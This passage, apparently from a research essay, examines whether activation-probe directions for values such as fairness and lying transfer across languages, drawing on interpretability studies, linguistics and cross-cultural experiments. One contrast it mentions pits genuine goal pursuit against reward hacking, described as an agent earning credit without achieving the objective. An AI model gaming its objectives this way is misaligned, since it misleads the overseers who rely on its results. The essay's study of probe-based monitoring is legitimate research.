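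In the three models of about seven billion parameters, English and French directions for the same value had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.95, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 for different values. The directions therefore distinguish the values in both languages. Similarity was lower in other comparisons. In LLaMA2-chat, the English directions differed from those for the other languages, which were more similar to each other. In BLOOMZ, the outliers were Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, the four languages with the least training text.

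To measure transfer, Xu and colleagues tested one language's direction on another language's texts. They counted a transfer as successful if the first language's direction was at least as accurate as the second language's own. In LLaMA2-chat and Qwen-chat, transfer succeeded mostly from the dominant languages to the others. In BLOOMZ, it succeeded both ways more often, except for the languages with extremely little text.

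This definition favours one-way transfer. A borrowed direction with 61% accuracy succeeds if the language's own direction is 60% accurate, but one with 95% accuracy fails if the language's own is 97% accurate. To check how much this mattered, Xu and colleagues sorted language pairs by which language had the more accurate direction. In LLaMA2-chat-7B, transfer from the language with the more accurate direction succeeded in about 55% of cases, and transfer the other way in about 6%. For BLOOMZ, the figures were 68% and 33%. Transfer is therefore more likely to succeed when the target language's own direction is less accurate, but it does not always succeed, and the researchers describe the question as open.

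### What carried-over labels can test

In a footnote, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that cultures may interpret the same value differently. Their example is duty, which some cultures connect mainly with individual responsibility and others with social obligation. They leave such differences to future work.

Because the translations keep their English labels, the accuracy figures above show whether a model places translations together, not whether speakers would apply their own word. Suppose one model represents *bu daode* much as the Beijing students used it, so that spitting scores above killing. It would get both wrong under the English labels. Another model that treats Chinese as English in different characters would get both right. The test therefore gives a higher score to the model that fits a single set of concepts shared by all languages.

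Xu and colleagues suggest that researchers could study cultural differences by looking at the errors an English direction makes in another language. This might be a good way to find cases worth examining, but an error could equally come from a bad translation or from a model that learned the language poorly. Native speakers would have to label the texts before researchers could identify the cause.

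Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?*, scored moral statements in English, Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese with a version of the multilingual model XLM-R. The scores in any two languages correlated at 0.92 to 0.98. Hämmerl and colleagues say this agreement may reflect the model's training rather than shared norms, because this version was trained partly on translated text to give sentences with the same meaning similar internal representations. They add that the statements were not chosen to bring out cultural differences, and ask whether such close alignment is desirable for moral norms.

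Native speakers sometimes reject labels based on English translations. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how language models respond to users' factual errors, a lead annotator labelled English translations of the models' answers. Two native speakers of each language then revised those labels using the original text. Both German annotators rejected "praise" as a label for some adjectives, including *bildhafte* ("vivid") and *praxisnah* ("practical"). The study had too few annotators to show how common such disagreements are. The annotators also saw the proposed labels first, which may have made them less likely to object.

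Value words are probably more prone to this than adjectives about writing style. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a comparison of toxicity classifiers in 17 languages, warns that cultural norms shape judgments of toxicity and that labels may drift between languages. Slurs and taboos often have no direct equivalent.

Automatic labels can also depend on the language of the text. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) had GPT-4o judge the same Igbo and Swahili answers in the original language and in English translation. The model called them harmful more often in English. A developer who labelled the data this way in English would therefore get different training examples from one who labelled it in Igbo, though the result doesn't show what Igbo speakers think.

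### Why accuracy within pairs says nothing about thresholds

The second limit of Xu and colleagues' design is that their accuracy measure compares the two texts in a pair. In monitoring, there is usually only one text, and the decision to flag it depends on whether its own score is high enough. This limit would remain even if every label were right.

Suppose that moving from English to Swahili adds the same vector *d* to every activation. A text with activation *r* used to score v·r along the direction *v*. It now scores

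v·(r + d) = v·r + v·d

so every score changes by the same amount, v·d. Within a pair, that amount cancels:

v·(r₊ + d) − v·(r₋ + d) = v·(r₊ − r₋)

The accuracy stays exactly the same however large the shift is. A threshold that worked in English might flag every Swahili text, or none.

AUROC also stays the same when all the scores in a language shift equally, but it is a stricter test than accuracy within pairs because it compares every positive text with every negative one. Suppose three pairs score 5 and 4, 3 and 2, and 1 and 0, with the positive text first. The positive text scores higher in each pair, so accuracy within pairs is 100%. But positive texts score higher in only six of the nine possible comparisons, so AUROC is 0.67. No single threshold classifies more than four of the six texts correctly. This could happen if the pairs had different subjects and the subject affected the score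 more than the value did.

Work on other kinds of classifier suggests that shifts between languages are common. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) studied systems that act on a model's answer only when the model's stated confidence is high enough. These systems did not use activation probes, but they had the same threshold problem. On items that a model answered correctly in both languages, its English answers passed a threshold of 0.9 more often than its answers in the other language, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average across 50 languages. On one set of tasks, the threshold that kept errors within 5% was 0.52 for English and ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 for other languages.

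*Omnilingual MT* (2026), a translation project covering 1,600 languages, corrects for such shifts in its toxicity classifier. It uses the classifier's scores on harmless, professionally written sentences in each language as a baseline. It also sets a separate threshold for each translation direction where data are available. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) tests calibration separately for much the same reason: a probe that ranks examples well can still be consistently overconfident or underconfident.

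### A thousand contrasts written in five languages

Scherbakov and colleagues had two language models write the stories for their 1,036 contrasts directly in each of five languages instead of translating them. The stories in each pair shared a setting and characters but showed different sides of the contrast. This is a better test of values across languages than using machine translation, since the Mandarin stories need not contain English turns of phrase.

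The labels still came from a single short description of each contrast, used for all five languages, and not from native speakers. For "genuine goal pursuit" against "reward hacking", the description contrasts an agent that works towards the intended objective with one that finds a way to get credit without achieving it.

The description also fixed the opposite, which helps determine the direction. Using the same opposite in both languages removes part of the difference between *bu daode* and *immoral* if the two terms contrast with other terms differently. But if researchers let speakers choose a natural opposite in each language, the directions might differ because of the opposites alone. A careful comparison would need to test both the shared opposite and the natural ones.

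Directions calculated from the other languages separated the stories in a left-out language with near-perfect AUROC. This wasn't simply because the other languages supplied more data. When Scherbakov and colleagues limited both directions to 150 stories per side, the direction from the other languages did as well as the language's own, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.000. But the stories were easy to sort because they were written to show a contrast clearly. In English, a simple classifier that counted words and two-word phrases reached a median AUROC of 0.986, though it scored only 0.834 on truthfulness against lying and 0.719 on egoism against altruism.

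The directions reflect more than word counts, though. For ten contrasts, the researchers replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with bland nouns such as *thing* and *place*, then recomputed the direction. In eight of the ten, the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original.

Good classification in a second language does not show that the two languages share one direction. Eight stories per side were enough to classify well but not to determine the direction precisely. With 128 per side, AUROC rose to 0.985–0.997, and the cosine similarity between two separately computed directions rose to 0.91–0.93.

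The direction for a value such as loyalty depended more on which model wrote the stories than on which language they were in. Directions from the two models' stories had a median cosine of about 0.87, compared with about 0.95 between the direction from one language and the direction from the other four. Sampling error cannot explain the lower figure, because there were more stories per model than per language.

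The language differences may still matter, because nearby concepts can also have very similar directions. In Qwen3-8B, warmth against coldness had a cosine of 0.943 with empathy against indifference, about the same as the typical cosine between languages. A cosine of 0.95 is therefore compatible with a difference in meaning as large as the one between warmth and empathy. The comparison is only rough, because directions from a single language contain more sampling error.

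#### The Mandarin stories

Mandarin differed consistently from the other four languages. For each pair of stories, Scherbakov and colleagues subtracted one story's activation from the other's. In Qwen3-8B, the Mandarin differences formed a separate cluster. At a middle layer, the median AUROC for distinguishing them from the other languages' differences was 0.942, and the AUROC exceeded 0.9 for 850 of the 1,036 contrasts. The medians were higher in Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b.

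The cluster is only weak evidence that Chinese divides values differently, because it was already present at the embedding layer, where the model has looked up a vector for each token but has not yet combined it with its context. The median AUROC at that layer was at least 0.97. Chinese characters and their tokens could produce such a difference even if the concepts were the same.

The displacement, measured as the average Mandarin difference minus the average for the other languages, was also small, at 9 to 12% of the length of the overall direction. A displacement of this size can still be easy to detect if it is consistent enough. Much of it was common to many contrasts, including ones with little in common, and the largest shared component explained 18 to 25% of the variation in the Mandarin displacements. A component that appears for both loyalty and correct computer code is unlikely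 to represent a Chinese concept of loyalty.

The remaining variation is more promising because a difference specific to one value would have to be there, though some of the variation is surely noise. To find that difference, researchers would need to remove the shared component and then check whether what is left predicts how native speakers label borderline cases.

### Moral posts translated into Polish

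*Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) gives the best evidence that labels given to English text can be reused when the text is translated into another language. Skórski used Claude Sonnet to translate about 50,000 English posts from Reddit and Twitter into Polish. Trained annotators had already labelled the posts for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The posts covered family quarrels, politics, protest movements and a hurricane.

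For the main comparison, Skórski used LaBSE, a model that represents sentences from many languages in one space. He then trained a linear classifier for each concern on these representations, in English and in Polish. These classifiers work much like probes, although LaBSE is not a chat model. The table gives the AUROC on posts held out from training.

| Moral concern | Reddit, English | Reddit, Polish | Twitter, English | Twitter, Polish |
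|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
| Fairness | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Loyalty | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.806 | 0.792 |
| Authority | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.837 | 0.818 |
| Sanctity | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.813 | 0.802 |

The Polish scores are all lower, by less than 0.02. Gaps were larger in some of the smaller collections of posts, reaching 0.047 for authority in tweets about the slogan "All Lives Matter". Skórski also trained the whole of a second model, mDeBERTa, instead of fitting a classifier to fixed representations, and again found final gaps below 0.02 in the comparisons shown.

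These are real social-media posts, full of slang and irony, so they are harder to classify than stories written to illustrate a value. The translations also had flaws. In one, a neutral English phrase about sleeping with someone became a coarse Polish one, which could easily change how a reader judges the speaker. A classifier still recovered the English labels almost as well from the translations as from the originals, which is good evidence that machine translation doesn't destroy moral meaning.

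Skórski says that the study cannot measure whether Polish readers would have given the same labels without having native speakers label the posts again. The study's design also gives little support for Skórski's claim that the larger gap for authority comes from real cultural differences in how Polish people express it. Polish speakers neither wrote nor labelled the posts, so cultural differences could enter only indirectly, through the translator's choice of words or LaBSE's representation of Polish. Ordinary translation loss would explain the gap at least as well.

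The result may also not extend to languages that are further from English or have less text available, such as Swahili or Khmer. Skórski expects it to hold for related Slavic languages, which seems reasonable given how complicated Polish grammar is.

### Scarce data or a different concept?

An English direction may work badly in another language for at least two reasons. The model may have been trained on too little text in that language to represent the concept well, which is a defect in the model. Speakers of the language may also divide the cases differently. That difference could appear even in a model that had learned both languages perfectly, and more training text might make it clearer.

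Xu and colleagues' results include a natural experiment. LLaMA2's training text included a little Finnish and Hungarian but no listed Tamil or Telugu, while BLOOMZ's included Tamil and Telugu but no Finnish or Hungarian. Both models received the same translated texts and labels. The accuracies below show how well each language's own direction sorted the pairs for deontology.

| Language | LLaMA2-chat-7B | BLOOMZ-7B1 |
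|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 83.4% | 64.1% |
| Hungarian | 81.4% | 62.3% |
| Tamil | 64.8% | 84.4% |
| Telugu | 59.0% | 83.7% |

Training data explains the reversal between the two models far better than Tamil or Finnish culture does, since Tamil speakers' idea of duty did not change from one model to the other. The "fairness" results for Chinese support the same explanation. In LLaMA2-chat-7B, accuracy was 10.5 percentage points lower in Chinese than in English. The gap was about three points in the similarly sized Qwen and BLOOMZ models, whose training data contained a much larger share of Chinese.

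Scarce data also affects contrasts that cultures are unlikely to disagree about. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared each language's direction for positive versus negative sentiment with a direction computed from several languages together. In Llama-3.2, the cosine was above 0.99 for English, German, Chinese and Indonesian but 0.970 for Javanese, which has much less text. In Qwen-3, the Javanese figure was 0.937. Javanese speakers presumably distinguish good feelings from bad ones, so a drop of this size doesn't have to reflect a difference in concepts.

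*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) cites findings that probe directions are less similar for lower-resource languages, and that directions for an "evil" persona transfer better from high-resource to low-resource languages. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) found that directions related to refusing requests are largely shared among languages in which a model has learned to behave safely, but much less so with some low-resource languages.

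By contrast, a probe can transfer perfectly when it is tested on simple facts in widely written languages. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on English lies about capital cities separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.0. Neither of the two causes of poor transfer was present, because data was plentiful and the correct answers were not in dispute.

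Most of the poor transfer in these studies probably comes from scarce data. But that conclusion depends heavily on the labels, which were carried over from English and reflect only the English concept. Such labels make conceptual differences hard to detect, so these results don't show that conceptual differences are rare.

There is some evidence that the languages in a model's training text influence its concepts even when English data is available. In a controlled experiment, *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained on English alone with models trained on English and a second language. The second language changed where English concepts fell along the same contrasts, and on average the change was largest in the middle layers. To illustrate, the paper suggests that a bilingual model might place *wedding dress* differently between red and white. The experiment doesn't show that the change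 matches how bilingual people think, and some of the change might come from the two languages sharing the model's limited capacity.

A difference between languages inside a model may not match a difference between their speakers. *One Model, Many Morals* found that models' moral judgments varied considerably by language while the reasoning behind them converged, with utilitarian reasoning most common in five of the six languages. The values that the models associated with each language matched those measured in the corresponding communities only sparsely and inconsistently. So even if a model has different directions for a value in English and Hindi, the Hindi direction may not represent what Hindi speakers mean by that value.

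A researcher could separate the two causes by comparing the value with a control concept that speakers of both languages apply in the same way, perhaps physical injury. The English probes for the two concepts should be equally accurate in English, because scarce data may affect a harder concept more. Native speakers of the second language should label the test texts, and they should agree with each other about equally on both concepts.

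If probes for loyalty and injury both had an AUROC of 0.95 in English, but loyalty fell to 0.75 and injury to 0.77 in Swahili, most of the loss would probably be due to scarce data or poor translation, because injury, the control, fell nearly as much as loyalty. If loyalty fell to 0.80 in Mandarin while injury fell only to 0.94, scarce data would be a much weaker explanation. The researcher could then check whether the errors occur in cases where English and Mandarin speakers disagree, such as spitting and killing.

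Mandarin is a better starting point than Swahili because models are trained on much more Mandarin text. A conceptual difference could exist in either language but would be easier to recognise in Mandarin. Researchers can also build the directions from Chinese material without relying on English examples, though they still need labels from native speakers.

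## Is fairness an English concept?

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues that the English word *fair* has no exact equivalent in any other language. If she is right, a developer who builds a fairness monitor in English starts with a value that other languages do not single out in the same way. How much that matters depends on whether speakers of those languages still object to the same things English speakers do.

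### The claim about the word

Wierzbicka (2006), in *English*, describes fairness as a key value of Anglo culture, her term for the culture shared by countries such as Britain, the United States and Australia. She says her native Polish has no word for it. She cites the legal scholar George Fletcher, who found it almost impossible to translate *fairness* into other European languages or into Semitic ones. German and Hebrew borrowed the English word, but French has neither borrowed it nor found a substitute.

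The word is also common. In a collection of spoken British English, *fair* occurs 101 times per million words and *just* 33 times. Some uses of *fair*, as in *fair hair*, have nothing to do with fairness. In Language Log's *No word for fair?* (2009), the linguist Mark Liberman estimated their share at about a quarter, based on American conversations. If the British share is similar, *fair* in the relevant sense is still more than twice as common as *just*.

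Wierzbicka points out that a person can be good alone but can be fair only in relation to someone else. Acting unfairly generally means doing something bad for another person. Fairness also differs from equality. ALTA's *Does Fairness Translate?* quotes a passage from her book in which she observes that a fair price need not be the same for everyone, but buyer and seller should both be able to regard it as justified. Similarly, a parent can be strict but fair.

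Dictionaries offer translations of "fair", such as French *juste* and German *gerecht*, but both can also mean "just". This makes the philosopher John Rawls's theory of "justice as fairness" hard to translate, because the phrase needs two different words. The German version kept the English word "fairness", as *Gerechtigkeit als Fairness*. A Swedish translator settled for a phrase meaning "justice as reasonableness".

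Some native speakers dispute that their language lacks an equivalent of *fair*. A Swedish reader of Liberman's article insisted that *rättvis* means exactly the same thing, though another Swede said that the related noun simply means "justice". A Slovenian reader considered *pošten* a nearly perfect match, and remembered children shouting that something was not *fer*, a borrowing from English. These are personal impressions, but they suggest that "no equivalent in any language" is too strong, and that it is safer to say many languages don't separate fairness from justice as English does.

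### Paraphrasing "fair" in simpler words

Wierzbicka needs a way to compare meanings without relying on English. If she defined *fair* as "just" or "equitable", those words would need translating too. So she paraphrases every word using only the primes, which she thinks every language can express. *Bad arguments*, a paper on the theory, gives about 60 firm candidates, including *someone*, *something*, *do*, *say*, *think*, *good*, *bad*, *because* and *not*.

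A linguist using this method studies how people use a word, writes a paraphrase that fits those uses, and compares it with a paraphrase of the nearest word in another language. The simplified illustration below, for "that's not fair", combines properties that Wierzbicka discusses but is not her own wording.

1. Someone did something.
2. This was bad for someone else.
3. When people do things of this kind with other people, they can't do some things.
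4. This someone did one of these things.
5. Other people can think the same about this.

The first two lines express the relation between two people. The third and fourth add rules for what people do together. Wierzbicka thinks *fair* got this part of its meaning from *fair play*, where *play* originally supplied the idea of rules. The last line bases the complaint on a standard that others could accept, which makes it more than a private grievance.

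French *juste* seems to need a different paraphrase. When the psychologist Jean Piaget asked French-speaking children for examples of what is not *juste*, their answers included lying, stealing and breaking things. An English-speaking child would probably call breaking a cup naughty rather than unfair, since it violates no rule of a shared activity. Yet the English translation of Piaget's book usually rendered *juste* as *fair*, so English readers could think he had studied how children develop a concept of fairness. The translator changed the label but kept the children's examples, much as a developer does when translating a labelled dataset.

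A paraphrase is a hypothesis about usage, and it isn't always clear what would refute it. Liberman found figurative uses of *fair play* from the fifteenth century, about a hundred years before those Wierzbicka relied on. He took her scholarship seriously but wanted a more testable argument, with quantitative evidence about usage across periods and languages.

Even if Wierzbicka is entirely right, Polish speakers can still understand fairness by following her paraphrase, since she holds that all languages share the primes it is built from. They lack only a single everyday word for that combination of primes.

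### The ultimatum game

The economist Bart Wilson used Wierzbicka's claim to question a common interpretation of the ultimatum game. In this experiment, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject small ones. Economists usually explain these rejections by saying people care about fairness.

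Wilson argued in *The Atlantic* in 2009 that if *fair* is peculiar to English, researchers shouldn't assume that every culture has the concept. He did not claim that only English speakers are fair. In *Moral sense*, Wierzbicka (2007) similarly criticizes scientists who describe a universal "moral sense". British philosophers coined that phrase, and she says that Spanish, German and Chinese have no equivalent.

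The journalist James Surowiecki replied that English has no single word for *Schadenfreude*, yet nobody concludes that Americans never enjoy other people's failures. He added that people in almost every place studied reject offers they consider unfair, although what counts as fair varies. Wilson answered that average offers around the world ranged from 26% to 48% of the money, so ideas of fairness differ a great deal.

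A project led by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, which published its first results in 2001, covered 15 small-scale societies. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga rejected almost no offers, however low. Some Au and Gnau people in Papua New Guinea rejected offers of more than half. Societies that traded more in markets and gained more from cooperation tended to make higher offers.

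These results count against the idea that everyone shares one standard of fair division, but they don't show that vocabulary causes the differences. Wilson himself noted that Americans' average offers ranged from 28% to 44% depending on the procedure, a spread of 16 percentage points, compared with 22 in the international figures he cited. Liberman had seen no convincing evidence that language affects how people play.

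The game also may not measure what *fair* means. One reader of Language Log pointed out that an offer of one dollar follows the rules, so the procedure is fair even though the result isn't. If Wierzbicka is right to emphasise rules, rejecting a low offer shows that people care about outcomes, which is only part of what English speakers call fairness.

### How children divide rewards

Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello (2015), in *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere*, observed how children shared and did not ask them to apply a word. They studied 155 children aged 4 to 11 from three communities. The 56 German children lived in a suburb. The 54 Samburu children came from a herding society in Kenya where elders hold most of the wealth and make many of the decisions. The 45 ≠Akhoe Hai||om children came from a community in Namibia that lives partly by gathering wild food and discourages people from accumulating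 wealth or status.

Two children at a time fished for cubes with magnetic rods. Some cubes were less magnetic and fell off easily, which let the researchers control the catch without the children noticing. In one condition each child caught six cubes, and in another one child caught nine and the other three. In a third, the experimenter fished and assigned nine cubes to one child and three to the other. The experimenter then gave the pair 12 treats in a single tube and left the children alone to divide the treats.

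German children divided the treats in close proportion to the work each child had done. Samburu children did not take work into account. The Hai||om children shared more equally than the other two groups, and work made only a small difference. *Some basic notions of fairness are culturally constructed*, BOLD's interview about the research, also reports that Samburu children shared the most unequally when they had contributed equally.

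None of the children were native English speakers, so on Wierzbicka's account their three languages had no equivalent of *fair* apart from the German borrowing. The children still behaved very differently, and the absence of the word cannot explain the differences. Schäfer and colleagues link them to how each society distributes resources, which seems more plausible, though three communities are too few to test this properly.

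Whether children can count may also matter. Jara-Ettinger, Kidd and colleagues (2015) report in *Native Amazonian children forego egalitarianism in merit-based tasks* that children in an Amazonian society stop dividing rewards equally in merit-based tasks when they learn to count. Schooling does not obviously explain the three-society result, because 81% of the Samburu children attended school, compared with 71% of the Germans and 51% of the Hai||om. But school attendance is only a rough guide to whether a child can count.

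The experiment recorded what children did, not what they thought was right. A child might take more because of status or boldness and still consider the split unfair. The results are therefore better evidence about sharing norms than about concepts, and only weak evidence of how adults in these communities would label a text.

### Equality and proportionality

The fishing game separates equality, where everyone gets the same amount, from proportionality, where each person's amount matches what they contributed. English speakers call both fairness. When both children catch six cubes, each gets six treats under either principle. When one catches nine and the other three, each still gets six under equality, but under proportionality they get nine and three.

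English speakers disagree about which principle *fair* refers to. The University of Pittsburgh's *Fair*, an entry in a project on the history of important words, quotes the former British prime minister David Cameron saying in 2010 that "fairness means giving people what they deserve". Someone campaigning for equal pay rises might use the same word for the opposite policy. A fairness monitor built in English can therefore favour one group of English speakers over another before anyone translates it.

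Psychologists have run into the same problem. Moral Foundations Theory holds that moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns, originally care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much people value each one. In 2023, Atari and colleagues published a revised version based on data from 25 populations. They concluded that equality and proportionality are separate concerns, so they replaced the single fairness scale with a scale for each.

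One reason for the revision was doubt about whether the old questionnaire worked in the same way everywhere. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. A test has it if people with the same level of a trait tend to give the same answers whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write the usual model of an answer to question *i* as

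Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the answer, and ξ is the trait the question is meant to measure, such as how much a person values equality. The loading λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, the intercept αᵢ is the expected answer when the trait is zero, and εᵢ is noise. Researchers check invariance at three levels, each stricter than the one before.

**Configural** invariance means the same questions belong together in each group. It fails if questions about equality and proportionality measure two separate traits in one country but a single trait in another.

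**Metric** invariance also requires equal loadings. If a question has a loading of 0.8 in one country and 0.1 in another, a strong commitment to equality will change the answer a lot in the first and barely at all in the second. With metric invariance, researchers can compare how the trait relates to other things, such as political views, across countries.

**Scalar** invariance also requires equal intercepts. Suppose the loading is 0.8 in both countries, but the intercept is 1 in the first and 2 in the second. People with a trait level of 3 will on average answer 3.4 in the first country and 4.4 in the second, although they value equality to the same degree. Researchers need scalar invariance to compare the countries' average scores and conclude that people in one value equality more.

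The old Moral Foundations Questionnaire did poorly on such checks. Iurino and Saucier (2020) examined a short form of it in 27 countries and could not establish that its five-part structure held across them. Fairness scores from these countries may therefore not be comparable, which makes it risky to rank the countries by how much their people care about fairness. The result does not show that people in any of them lack a concept of fairness.

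Sühr and colleagues argue that the same caution applies when researchers give human questionnaires to language models. A model will produce a score, but the questions may not measure the same thing in a model as in people, so researchers would first have to establish that they do.

### Fairness directions in models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for fairness in 14 models. They started with an established set of short moral scenarios in English and used GPT-5-mini to expand it to about 200 for each moral concern. They computed the direction as the difference in means between the fairness scenarios and scenarios that break a social convention. Xu and colleagues used stereotype sentences for fairness instead.

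In the seven models without instruction training, every direction separated Reddit posts that people had labelled with its moral concern from non-moral posts, with an AUROC above 0.55. But the median AUROCs across those models were low, ranging from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority, with the other three concerns, including fairness, in between. This is better than guessing but much too weak for a monitor. In three of the four Llama models, the fairness direction reversed at some layers, so that posts about fairness scored lower than non-moral ones.

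In 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, although Moral Foundations Theory groups fairness with care because both protect individuals. Yu and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for compliance, which may draw fairness, loyalty and authority together. The examples could also be responsible, since Yu and colleagues count fraud and cheating as fairness violations, and both break rules, as defying authority does. If Wierzbicka is right that *fair* involves rules for what people do together, a direction for the English word might well lie near authority. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

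Yu and colleagues also used a second network to break activations into simpler features and looked for those most similar to each direction. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the features they assigned to fairness included one for descriptions of laws, policies and institutional decisions, and another for discussions of the strength of evidence in scientific studies. The first fits the idea of rules, but the second seems to have little to do with how people share things.

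When the researchers steered models along the fairness direction, the models' fairness scores on the revised questionnaire generally rose. But they calculated those scores by averaging the questions on equality and proportionality. A one-point rise in either would raise the fairness score by half a point, and a one-point rise in one would cancel a one-point fall in the other. The result therefore doesn't show which kind of fairness the direction promotes.

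In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained separate probes for six moral concerns, including fairness versus cheating, on three models from the OLMo family. Each probe was trained on 32 sentence pairs, each with one moral and one neutral sentence. At a middle layer of the smallest model, the fairness direction had a cosine similarity of 0.29 with both loyalty and authority, 0.26 with care and 0.20 with sanctity. Again, fairness was not especially close to care, although the differences are small.

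The fairness probe reached 100% accuracy at its best layers, but its direction often changed with the sample of training pairs. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed each direction from random resamples of the pairs and called it stable if the new directions had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original. In the larger 7B model, the fairness direction was stable at only 7 of 32 layers, the fewest of the six concerns, while the sanctity direction was stable at 29.

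A second check used the independently written scenarios that Yu and colleagues had expanded. At one layer of the 7B model, the fairness direction from five of those scenarios was almost at right angles to the direction from Reblitz-Richardson's own sentences, with a cosine of only 0.14. Five scenarios are very few, so sampling error must explain much of the gap. But both datasets were in English, so a researcher who found a similarly low cosine between English and Polish would have to rule out a difference between the datasets before attributing it to the languages.

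Both studies used English material. Yu and colleagues compared models from Western and Chinese developers, but this comparison tests how training differs, not how Chinese speakers use a word. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how their results extend to other languages.

### Model decisions and native moral profiles

*One Model, Many Morals* covers several languages, though it examines models' decisions instead of their activations. Part of the study used moral dilemmas that people had judged independently in six languages. The models' weighted F1, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The labels are native to each language, so translating the dilemmas cannot explain the higher score in English.

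The dataset also includes the annotators' scores on the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The researchers tested whether these scores predicted the models' choices. Fairness was negatively associated with the choices in English and positively associated with them in Spanish. None of the moral concerns was significantly associated with the choices in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi, and care was not significantly associated with them in any of the six languages.

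The study's other analysis of fairness gave the opposite signs. Across 264,897 decisions on translated dilemmas, the researchers measured how many words in each dilemma were associated with each moral concern. More fairness words made a model more likely to call an action permissible in English and less likely in Spanish. The two analyses use different dilemmas and measure different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but neither is good evidence that these models have a stable "English" or "Spanish" way of valuing fairness. The second analysis also used an English list of moral words translated into the other languages, so its Spanish fairness score depends on the translations that Wierzbicka disputes.

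The analysis of native profiles again merged equality and proportionality into one fairness score. If models' choices in Hindi followed equality and went against proportionality, the two effects could cancel out and look like no association.

None of these studies looked for separate directions for equality and proportionality. A researcher could do so with stories modeled on the fishing game, in which two people work and then share 12 treats. Let A, B, C and D be a model's average activations on four kinds of story.

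| Story | Work | Treats | Equal? | Proportional? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 6 and 6 | 9 and 3 | No | No |
| C | 9 and 3 | 6 and 6 | Yes | No |
| D | 9 and 3 | 9 and 3 | No | Yes |

Subtracting the average of the "no" stories from the average of the "yes" stories for each principle gives

equality = (A + C − B − D) / 2

proportionality = (A + D − B − C) / 2

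If we add the two directions, C and D cancel and leave A − B. A developer who used only clear-cut examples, where both principles agree, would get this same direction. It might classify those examples perfectly, but it would contain no information about how the model distinguishes C from D, the stories people are most likely to argue about. Subtracting one direction from the other gives C − D, which isolates that difference.

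A German researcher could then ask native speakers which stories are *fair* and which are *gerecht*, and check whether the two words correspond to different mixtures of the directions. Researchers would also need to check the labels for A and B in some communities, since the Samburu children often divided treats unequally after equal work.

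## Lying: falsehood, disbelief and intent to deceive

A typical lie is a false statement that the speaker disbelieves and makes to deceive someone. In 1981 the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay proposed that the clearest examples of the English word *lie* have all three components, and that people also use the word, less confidently, when one or two are missing. Speakers of some other languages weigh the components differently. A probe for lying may depend on any of the three, and we can't tell which from clear examples because they have all three.

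### Eight stories about lying

Coleman and Kay wrote eight short stories, one for each combination of the three components. English speakers said whether a character in each story had lied and how sure they were that others would agree. Their answers gave a score from 1, for a confident "no", to 7, for a confident "yes". To rank the components, Coleman and Kay compared stories that differed in exactly two of them, such as a false statement that the speaker believes and a true one that the speaker disbelieves. They concluded that disbelief matters most, then intent to deceive, then falsity (quoted in hellog, 2016, a blog on the history of English).

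*Indonesians Do Not Believe in Lying* (Adha, 2020) translated the stories into Indonesian, changed some names and details to suit local readers, and asked 120 people online whether the characters had told a lie (*bohong*). Adha excluded 18 people who gave unexpected answers to the two clearest stories. The table shows the average scores of the other 102.

| What the character does | False | Disbelieved | Meant to deceive | Score |
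|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies having eaten a cake | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6.89 |
| Praises a dismal dinner party to be polite | Yes | Yes | No | 5.25 |
| Hides a trip to play video games by saying he will pass a shop, which has in fact moved | Yes | No | Yes | 5.05 |
| Confuses two patients' operations | Yes | No | No | 4.59 |
| Claims to be ill to avoid a test, and turns out to be ill | No | Yes | Yes | 3.27 |
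| Dodges a question about seeing an ex-boyfriend by saying, truly, that he has been ill | No | No | Yes | 3.22 |
| Calls in sick on the day of a football match, and turns out to have been poisoned | No | Yes | No | 1.63 |
| Says truthfully who moved a chess piece | No | No | No | 1.24 |

All four false statements scored higher than all four true ones. We can estimate a component's overall effect by subtracting the average score of the four stories without it from the average of the four with it. This gives 3.1 points for falsity, 1.4 for intent and 0.7 for disbelief, the reverse of the English order.

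The relative importance of intent and disbelief is less certain than the importance of falsity. Among true statements, intent alone scored well above disbelief alone (3.22 against 1.63), but among false ones disbelief scored slightly higher (5.25 against 5.05). The story about calling in sick is also a weak test of disbelief, because the man already has a slight stomach ache when he phones and may half believe what he says.

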